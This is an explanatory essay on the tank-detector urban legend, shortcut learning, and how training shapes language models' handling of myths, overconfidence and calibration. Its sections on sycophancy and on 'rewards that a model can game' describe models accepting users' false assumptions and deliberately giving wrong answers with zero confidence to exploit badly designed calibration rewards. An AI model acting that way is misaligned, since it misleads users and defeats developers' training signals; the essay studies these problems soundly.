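In a typical version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it sorts the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Somebody eventually notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

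### The search for a source

The writer Gwern Branwen wanted to cite the original report, but Branwen and several others searched for more than five years and found only secondary sources that cited each other. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which Branwen first published in 2011 and later expanded, collects versions of the story from several decades.

The earliest printed version in the collection is in a 1992 article by Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus. They introduce the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the approach to AI that uses neural networks) and cite no source. Hubert Dreyfus published nearly the same passage in a book that year, but without the words "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Later writers who give a source tend to cite Dreyfus or someone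 more recent.

The details vary a great deal:

| Year of the version | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny days (tanks) and cloudy days |
| 1998 | Trees with and without tanks behind them | Cloudy days (tanks) and sunny days |
| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks in the 1991 Gulf War | Flattering photographs and fuzzy spy photographs |
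| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Cloudy and clear skies |
| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Two rolls of film, developed differently |
| 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning and afternoon shadows |

One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons.

Warnings that the story may be false tend to disappear as people repeat it. Neil Fraser (1998) wrote that it "might be apocryphal". *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) tells a very similar story, including the Pentagon, the mainframe computer and the 200 photographs, but presents it as fact and reverses the weather.

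Branwen concludes that the event probably never happened. When a famous story is true, a persistent searcher can usually find at least a hint of an obscure original report. Here, every source leads back to someone who heard the story from someone else, and almost every detail that could vary differs between versions.

### A real project and a question from the audience

Some evidence supports the story. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told it as fact in a 2011 video. He gave details of a similar mistake he had spotted himself, in a friend's program for distinguishing Bach's chorales from students' work, but said only that the tank incident happened at "one of our research institutions".

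The Army did pay for a tank detector. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that he and his colleagues at Philco-Ford had worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Neither his account nor the paper he published with N. C. Randall in 1964 mentions a failure. The project's final reports could in principle describe one, but according to Kanal, the Army classified them because the method worked so well. A related technical report from 1962 describes processing the photographs in a way that removes differences in overall brightness, which would have made it hard for the network to rely on sunshine.

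This project weakened one argument against the story. Kaufman had reasoned that the event could have happened only five to ten years before 1992, so it was suspicious that people were already calling it a legend. When a reader told him about the 1964 paper, he acknowledged that researchers had started on the problem much earlier than he had thought.

The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Branwen quotes, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier where a speaker described training a network to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

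Fredkin did not say that anyone tested his suggestion. Branwen's theory is that people who liked the objection repeated it until they were describing the possible flaw as an actual one, and that later storytellers added the Pentagon's test and the embarrassing discovery. The theory is plausible but unproven. Fredkin was remembering an event from about fifty years before and did not name the speaker. Branwen thinks the talk was about Kanal and Randall's project, but the match is loose, because Fredkin remembered a "random net" and Kanal's team set their network's weights by statistical methods.

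### The lesson without the event

Image classifiers do learn accidental features of their data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that identified horses by a copyright watermark in the corner of the photograph. It no longer recognized a horse when the researchers removed the watermark from the picture, and it labelled a picture of a sports car on a meadow "horse" when they added one. This was an older kind of classifier, and a neural network trained on the same collection relied on the animal instead.

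A closer parallel to the story involves real tanks. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a standard collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image and trained a modern neural network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other researchers had reported this problem with the collection in 2004.

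That test shows that a network can get the answer from the ground alone, but not that it ignores a vehicle it can see. Shaya's second test, on 40 types of civilian vehicle, shows the practical harm. A network that scored 96.8% on scenes like those in its training data scored 22.8% on new scenes. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles without their surroundings, it scored 30.8% on those from the new scenes, so the background had been causing some of its errors.

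People keep repeating the story partly because its lesson is true. Fraser wrote that it "doesn't really matter" whether the event happened, because it illustrates the problem perfectly. A teacher who thinks this way has no reason to look for a source. A student who checks whether networks make such mistakes will find that they do, and may become more confident that the Army's network did. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, lists the story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", although one of the reports attached to that entry is Branwen's article, which argues that the incident never happened.

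Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. It doesn't show how common or serious the problem is, and researchers who build tools to detect such mistakes need real cases to test them on. Knowing the story may not prevent the mistake either. Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, had students photograph 54 kinds of insect, one kind at a time. His classifier learned to recognize the bubbles in the alcohol around the specimens, because the bubbles differed from day to day. He called this "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)", so he evidently knew the story.

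Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the problem, since modern networks usually work well on new kinds of images. Shaya's results are a substantial counterexample, at least for radar.

A model asked whether the Army really built a tank detector that learned the weather could answer:

The story of a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks is probably untrue. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published the earliest known printed version in 1992, called it a legend and gave no source, and later versions differ on the date, the tanks and the weather. It may have started with Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk, probably in the 1960s, that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone checked. The Army did fund a tank detector in the early 1960s, but one of its developers recalled that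 it worked well. Image classifiers can make this kind of mistake, though. In 2019 researchers described one that recognized horses by a copyright watermark.

### How models do on popular myths

The closest evidence on how models would handle the tank story comes from tests on better-known myths. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who created the TruthfulQA questions in 2021, found that the best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. By 2025, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the strongest model was probably close to human performance on a version with two answer choices per question.

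In that version, too, an accidental feature helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as right or wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative words helped most, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often some form of "no". A model could therefore raise its score by tending to disagree. That tendency would also help with the tank story, but not with COMPAS, because parts of the popular account are true.

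Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 myths from a book that debunks them, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. The models had to answer "True" or "False" and then explain. They accepted far fewer myths than people, who believed 63% and 51% of them in the two sets of human results used for comparison.

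Koopman and Zuccon then tested whether they could sway the models. They had a model write one passage refuting each myth and another defending it, and supplied one of these passages along with the myth:

| Share of myths accepted | Myth alone | With a refutation | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 65% |
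| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |

When given a passage defending the myth, three of the four models lost most or all of their advantage over people. Starting the prompt with "I truly believe" also made models accept more myths. Passages from an ordinary web search generally made them accept fewer, although Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 10%.

The scoring treats every item as plainly false, but a few are disputable, such as "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people". A model that answered "True" to one of these and explained the disagreement would still have counted as believing a myth. This matters when scores are low, because 8% is only four myths.

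Models also do worse when a question assumes a myth is true. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots on 20 myths about the brain and learning. Asked directly, the chatbots misjudged 26% to 27% of the statements, while teachers in most earlier studies misjudged 40% to 60%. When a question assumed the myth, for example by requesting teaching ideas for "visual learners", the chatbots failed to point out the mistake 51% to 66% of the time. Instructing them to correct unsupported assumptions reduced this to between 14% and 24%, while asking for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only a little.

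The user's tone and the length of the answer matter too. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 of 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting false or controversial claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. Correcting a story takes more words than repeating it, and instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

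### Widely debunked and rarely debunked myths

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people in Spain and three models, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, on a list of 18 myths and 10 facts about autism. It reports an average error rate of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people.

The models did better than people on "screen use causes autism" and "autism is a mental illness", which medical sources directly reject. They did worse than people on claims about autistic people's feelings and abilities, such as "autistic people have no empathy" and "repetitive behaviors serve no purpose". Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel suggest that models learn to reject a myth when many texts plainly refute it. Fewer texts refute the subtler myths, and much clinical writing describes autism in terms of what people lack. Models also have only texts to learn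 from, whereas someone with an autistic friend can see that the claim about empathy is wrong.

This explanation could also account for the good results on psychology myths, since Koopman and Zuccon took their myths from a book that refutes them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that post-training, the later stage of training, also reduces common misconceptions.

But the autism figures are shaky. In the paper's own table, people agreed with the 18 myths about 22% of the time on average. Counting their mistakes on the facts raises the error rate only to about 24%, not 36.2%. Averaging people's agreement with all the different statements, true and false, gives 37%. If the paper counted agreement with true statements as an error, the models may have scored worse partly because they knew more facts. The paper also doesn't give the models' results on individual myths, so readers can't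 check the contrast between the two kinds.

Two other studies offer some support for that contrast. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to requests for advice. When users mentioned that they were autistic, the models disproportionately advised them to avoid stressful situations that fit stereotypes of autism. In *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*, four models all rejected the well-known myth that eating too much sugar causes diabetes but accepted a more obscure claim about the cosmetic benefits of water used to wash rice.

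Nobody seems to have tested models on the tank story, but it probably resembles the widely debunked myths more than the subtle ones. Branwen wrote an article about this exact claim and called it an urban legend in the title. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020), a review of how networks learn accidental features, cites the article, and many people who tell the story call it apocryphal. A current model will therefore probably express doubt if asked whether the event happened.

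A model is more likely to tell the tank story as fact when asked for a memorable example of biased training data than when asked whether the story is true, since many of the texts that use it as an example tell it as fact. A test of models on this case should therefore include both kinds of question.

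## Why training favours the popular version

Pretraining favours the popular version of a case when most similar texts contain it. Post-training could remove this preference, but common ways of grading and rating answers may strengthen it.

### Counting documents

Suppose 100 documents in the pretraining data complete the same sentence about a famous case. Ninety give the popular version and ten give the correction. For each document, pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the words that came next. If the model gives the popular version a probability of *q* and the correction 1 − *q*, the average penalty is:

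−0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*)

| Probability of the popular version (*q*) | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 |

The penalty is lowest when *q* is 0.9, the popular version's share of the documents. The formula is the same whichever version is true.

If 90% of the training text about a case repeats the popular version, 10% gives the correction, and a model learns those proportions, a chatbot that samples its words according to their probabilities would give the correction in one answer out of ten. If the chatbot always picked the most likely continuation instead, it would never give the correction.

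How often the correction appears depends on the context, as it probably does for the tank story. Suppose 80 of the 100 documents mention the case in passing as an example, and only two of these include the correction. The other 20 discuss whether the case is true, and eight of these include the correction. The model then predicts the text best by giving the correction a probability of 2.5% after a request for an example and 40% after a question about whether the case is true. Corrections also tend to repeat a claim before rebutting it, which gives the model another copy of the popular version to learn from.

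Rarity can also stop a model from stating a correction accurately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the data is true. Their clearest example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That share is a good estimate of how often the model will need a birthday that was not in its data, and a model that has learned to write like its data will then supply a plausible date. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because many texts repeat them.

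Barenstein found 998 extra people in ProPublica's COMPAS data. The number is arbitrary, like a person's birthday, and a model couldn't work it out from anything else in the dispute. A model might have learned that somebody corrected the data and still invent the figure.

### The marks of reliable writing

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style matters when two versions appear equally often. They invented 1,000 people and produced ten short biographies of each, five in one style and five in another. The two sets disagreed about every fact, such as the person's birth date and university. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the biographies and checked which version of each fact it then considered more probable. A model with no preference would score 50%:

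| Comparison | Share of facts on which the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper style over novel style | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel style | 61.8% |
| Newspaper style over social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper style over scientific report | 50.3% |

Llama 2 also learned faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts when nothing contradicted them. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

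Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added unattributed biographies that mostly agreed with one group. The model then preferred that group's version, even for people the added biographies didn't cover. Adding texts also changed the model's preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when the added texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and the model preferred novels when nine out of ten supported the novels.

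The biographies were artificial, and the researchers only trained existing models further, so they did not show that pretraining creates the preference in this way. If it does, the popular versions of the AI ethics cases benefit, because newspapers spread several of them. Their advantage over Barenstein's correction and the criticism of the "homemaker" analogy would come from agreeing with most other texts. Style alone would not be enough, because the correction and the criticism appeared in scientific papers.

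### Scattered errors and coherent ones

Frequency and style do not explain why a model might prefer a correct answer to an equally common wrong one. One proposed explanation is that training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text, because predictable text takes less space to store. Suppose half of the solutions to a set of algebra problems are wrong. A single rule reproduces all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be memorized one by one. But if the errors all follow the same false rule, the model can learn that rule as easily as the true one. On this argument, training should filter out scattered errors but not a coherent set of false claims.

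Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the prediction by training small models from scratch. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or errors from a consistent false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Krestnikov then calculated how much probability the model gave to the correct solution:

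share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P(all possible wrong solutions)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The table also includes larger models that Krestnikov trained on more problems and tested on new ones:

| Size of model (parameters) | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
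| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors but none over the coherent rule. In the main experiment, they had no advantage over either in models smaller than 86 million parameters. The one exception among coherent rules was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, which left the correct solution with 55.6%. Krestnikov also swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example replacing every "France" with "Japan", and the models did not prefer the true paragraphs.

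These results fit the compression argument but do not establish it. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov relied on an experiment with several false rules. With two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of head-to-head comparisons with a wrong one, up from 47%. But its share of the probability stayed at about 48%. The wrong solutions had split the rest between them, so each was easier to beat. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

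A chatbot that gives one answer can still favour the popular version when critics offer several different corrections. Suppose a model gives the popular version a probability of 40% and each of three corrections 20%. The corrections total 60%, but the popular version is the most likely single answer. This could easily happen with COMPAS, because one critic discusses the choice of measure, another discusses the error in the data, and a third discusses the use of arrests.

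The claim that a popular version behaves like a coherent error is an inference, not an experimental result. The five-car claim fits well, since people repeat the same number and comparison. The tank story fits only partly, because its weather, date and tanks vary, although the network learns the wrong thing in every version. If the analogy holds, training would leave a model unsure of the story's details but confident that the event happened.

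The real cases are harder than the algebra in one way. A model can learn the rules of algebra from other problems and work out the correct answer, but no rule would let it work out whether Amazon's recruiters used the company's tool. The Chilean water figure is an exception, because dividing it by the population exposes the mistake.

Even when a problem has a provable answer, a model may prefer a coherent error if the error is more common in its training data. Krestnikov varied the share of false solutions in the training data of a model with 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and train on much more varied text.

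### What a dispute leaves behind

Pretraining gives the minority version some probability, so a dispute in the data should make a model's answers less consistent. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DYNAMICQA* with 694 questions about facts that Wikipedia editors had changed back and forth in controversial articles. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, every question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Llama 2 and Mistral varied more in their answers on the disputed facts than on facts nobody had edited, while Qwen2 showed almost no difference.

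Marjanović and colleagues also gave the models a passage containing a different answer. Llama 2 switched to that answer for 78% of the unedited facts but only 64% of the disputed ones, and the other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. The two sets of questions came from different sources, which could explain part of the gap. If the pattern holds for larger models, a correction found by a web search may have the least effect on the subjects where people disagree, though the researchers suggest that larger models would show weaker effects.

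### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train and select models partly by their scores on tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares the models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a student's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

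"I don't know": 0

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is better even when *p*, the chance of being right, is only 0.1. If a wrong answer lost the student *L* points, a guess would be worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and the student should guess only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

Kalai and colleagues prove the more general result that declining to answer is never a model's best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probability it assigns to the grader accepting each answer. They examined ten popular tests of language models, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

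Their experiment shows the cost of caution. They asked four models 4,326 short factual questions, then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent:

| | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
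| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds, but every model also gave fewer right answers. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject the safeguard.

Developers also use this kind of grading as a direct reward in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of a training method that gives no reward for a response to a mathematics problem unless the response contains a matching number. It also notes that the argument is limited for open questions, where guessing raises the average score only if the model has some idea of the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average.

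*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) offers some evidence that rewards affect how often a model declines to answer. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave full credit for either a right answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model had rarely declined before, but afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in one set, mostly ones it would have got wrong. The study compared the same model before and after this training, so it does not show that right-or-wrong rewards had caused the earlier guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but does not test their effects separately.

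The incentive works slightly differently in disputed cases, because a model may know both sides. Suppose a test asks whether Amazon's AI rejected women, and the model estimates a 90% chance that the answer key contains "yes" and a 10% chance that it contains "no". Answering "yes" then has an expected score of 0.9, answering "no" has 0.1, and explaining that the evidence is disputed has 0. However much the model knows about the case, it scores best by guessing what the test's author believed. If the author knows the correction, as with the myths in TruthfulQA, the same incentive favours the correction.

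### Raters and confident wording

Many questions have no answer key, so developers also ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. They often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If the people comparing answers prefer confident wording, the language model learns to use it.

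In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined models and rating data from several stages of training. They concluded that people are biased against text that expresses uncertainty and that training on human ratings is a key contributor to models' overconfidence.

A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose a confident answer over a hedged one 60% of the time, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1. Developers normally add a penalty, with a strength β, for moving too far from the original model. In the standard mathematical version of this training, the best possible result multiplies the original odds of a confident answer by:

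1.5^(1/β)

If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally hedged in half its answers would end up hedging in fewer than 2%. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the change would be smaller.

Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompts encouraged such expressions, the models used confident ones more often than doubtful ones, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

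Readers treat an answer without a hedge much like one that includes a claim of certainty. In a trivia game, 25 people saw the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers with hedged openings. Readers will probably take the popular version as confident if it has no hedge, even when it includes no words such as "I'm certain".

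*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the finding that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, but it cites earlier work for this, so it adds little independent support. The finding also doesn't imply that raters who dislike "I'm not sure" dislike every answer that mentions a dispute. They might welcome a plain account of Northpointe's reply, and then their preference for confidence would discourage vague hedging but not a faithful report.

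### Missing knowledge or brevity

A rival explanation is that the model has learned about the dispute but omits it to keep the answer short. This is plausible, since *Phare* found that instructions to be brief made many models worse at resisting misinformation. But there may also be pressure towards longer answers, since language models that grade answers tend to favour them even when they contain errors, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

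Models can make claims that they would reject in another setting. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made a false claim to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers argue that a model commits to an early mistake and then generates claims to justify it. A model that begins "Yes, COMPAS is biased" might similarly justify that opening and never reach Northpointe's reply. Neither missing knowledge nor brevity would then be the cause of the omission.

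A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking a model two questions in separate conversations. In one, the tester would ask directly how critics responded to a famous finding. In the other, the tester would ask an open question about the case and invite an answer of several paragraphs.

| Direct question about the reply | Long answer to the open question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
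| Misses or invents the reply | Omits it | The model did not learn it |
| Describes it correctly | Includes it, although short answers do not | Brevity |
| Describes it correctly | Omits it | A preference for the popular version or for assured wording, or commitment to the opening |

Asking directly about a reply reveals that one exists, so the tester should also ask about invented replies to findings that nobody disputed. A model that describes those too is making things up. With an open-weight model, the tester could also ask the same questions of the version from before post-training. If that version mentions the reply more often in answers of the same length, post-training probably caused the omission.

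Results on other subjects suggest that models omit some facts they never learned and others they did learn. The models in Thelwall's study failed to identify most retracted articles even when he asked directly, while GPT-4o often accepted false assumptions about political parties whose positions it could state correctly. Omissions within a single case may therefore have different explanations. Northpointe's reply appears in many accounts of COMPAS, so a model that omits it has probably still learned it. Barenstein's correction is much less widely known, so a model may omit it because it never learned it.

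## How training could produce faithful uncertainty

Grading answers as simply right or wrong encourages models to guess. Researchers have instead rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately. They have also prompted models to hedge when unsure, rewritten their answers and tried to remove outdated claims from them. Nearly all of this work uses questions with one correct answer, so a developer would have to adapt it for a dispute like the one over COMPAS.

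### Measuring whether wording matches confidence

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithful uncertainty in 16 models. Their method has three steps:

1. A second model splits an answer into claims and rates how decisively the answer states each one, from 0 to 1.
2. The tested model answers the same question 20 more times. Its internal confidence in a claim is the share of those answers that support the claim, and an answer that doesn't bear on it counts as half.
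3. The average gap between decisiveness and confidence gives the score:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

One of their examples is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two claims. Suppose the answer's decisiveness and the model's confidence are both 1 for his profession, but for the year the decisiveness is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.9. The answer then understates the model's confidence in the year. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, so the score is 0.85.

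To score a model on a whole set of questions, Liu and colleagues sort its answers into ten bands of confidence and give each band equal weight. Otherwise a model that was nearly always sure could score well by never hedging. A model whose wording always matches its confidence scores 1. One that is always fully decisive scores 0.5, because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence is small in the high bands and large in the low ones, and averages 0.5.

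Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often gave fully decisive answers even when their resampled answers disagreed with one another.

Scores between 0.5 and 1 are harder to interpret than they look. If a model words every claim with the same decisiveness *d*, whatever its confidence, its score is:

1 − [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²]/2

This is 0.5 when *d* is 1, but 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. A model that hedged everything by half would therefore beat every model in the study, although readers could not tell from its wording how confident it was. A tester also has to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence. Liu and colleagues found only a weak connection between the two in most models.

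### Hedging phrases and reasoning

A model could use hedging phrases differently from people and still be understood if it used them consistently. For example, readers could learn that a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident. Liu and Cohan tested for this consistency by using a model's average confidence for each phrase on one set of questions to predict its confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. The errors were larger on other sets for all 13 models, so a reader who had learned what a model's phrases meant on one subject could be misled on another.

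Models that write out their reasoning before they answer might be expected to do better, since they have room to consider their doubts. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two small models with versions that other researchers had trained further on long written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the scores changed as follows:

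| | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The training taught the models to write more hesitantly, questioning and correcting themselves more often, but it did not make them less confident. Their wording now expressed more doubt than they had, whereas models usually express too little. Gani and colleagues scored the reasoning steps as well as the final answer, so a user who reads only the answer may not see this hesitation. The training also covered only mathematics and science.

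Gani and colleagues estimated the confidence shown in the table from the model's internal activity, because resampling is awkward for long reasoning. They also tried a method based on the probabilities of individual words, and a form of resampling that restarts the reasoning at each step. The three methods often gave different estimates for the same text. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated by resampling. A developer who trains a model to match its wording to its confidence has to choose one of these estimates, and the choice could change the result.

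### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can ask a model to state a confidence with each answer and make the reward depend on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this formula, where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

The squared part is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right:

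| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model does best by stating 0.7. In general, if its chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is:

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected score is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

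Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a different proper rule, in which a right answer earns the logarithm of *q* and a wrong one the logarithm of 1 − *q*. Both groups trained small models and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right:

| Study | Test questions | Error without the new reward | Error with it |
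|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Same kind as in training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Same kind as in training (trivia) | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Medical exams | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Damani and colleagues compare their model with one that received ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, while Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare theirs with the original model. Accuracy hardly changed on the kinds of questions used in training. The confidence scores also became more informative. In the trivia test, the chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

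The weaker results on unfamiliar questions matter for AI ethics because a developer is unlikely to train a model on every disputed case. Damani and colleagues also found that their model still tended to assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other on unfamiliar subjects.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. When Damani and colleagues just told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

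### Rewards that a model can game

A badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the developer drops the first *a* from the formula, leaving only the Brier score. A model with a 70% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.21 if it states a confidence of 70%. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0%, it gets the maximum reward, which is 0.

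Adding a point for a right answer fixes this for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic rule. With a 50% chance of being right, a model would expect 0.5 from the added point and −0.69 from the logarithm, a total of −0.19, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would still score 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model answer first and rewarding only the confidence it stated afterwards, so it could gain nothing by changing the answer.

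In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards are safe. For example, a reward whose Brier part is multiplied by a constant is safe only if the constant is at most 1. In their experiments, models learned to game unsafe rewards on some questions in ordinary datasets. They also proved that a developer can build safe rewards from the exam-style penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, by averaging over different penalties for a wrong answer.

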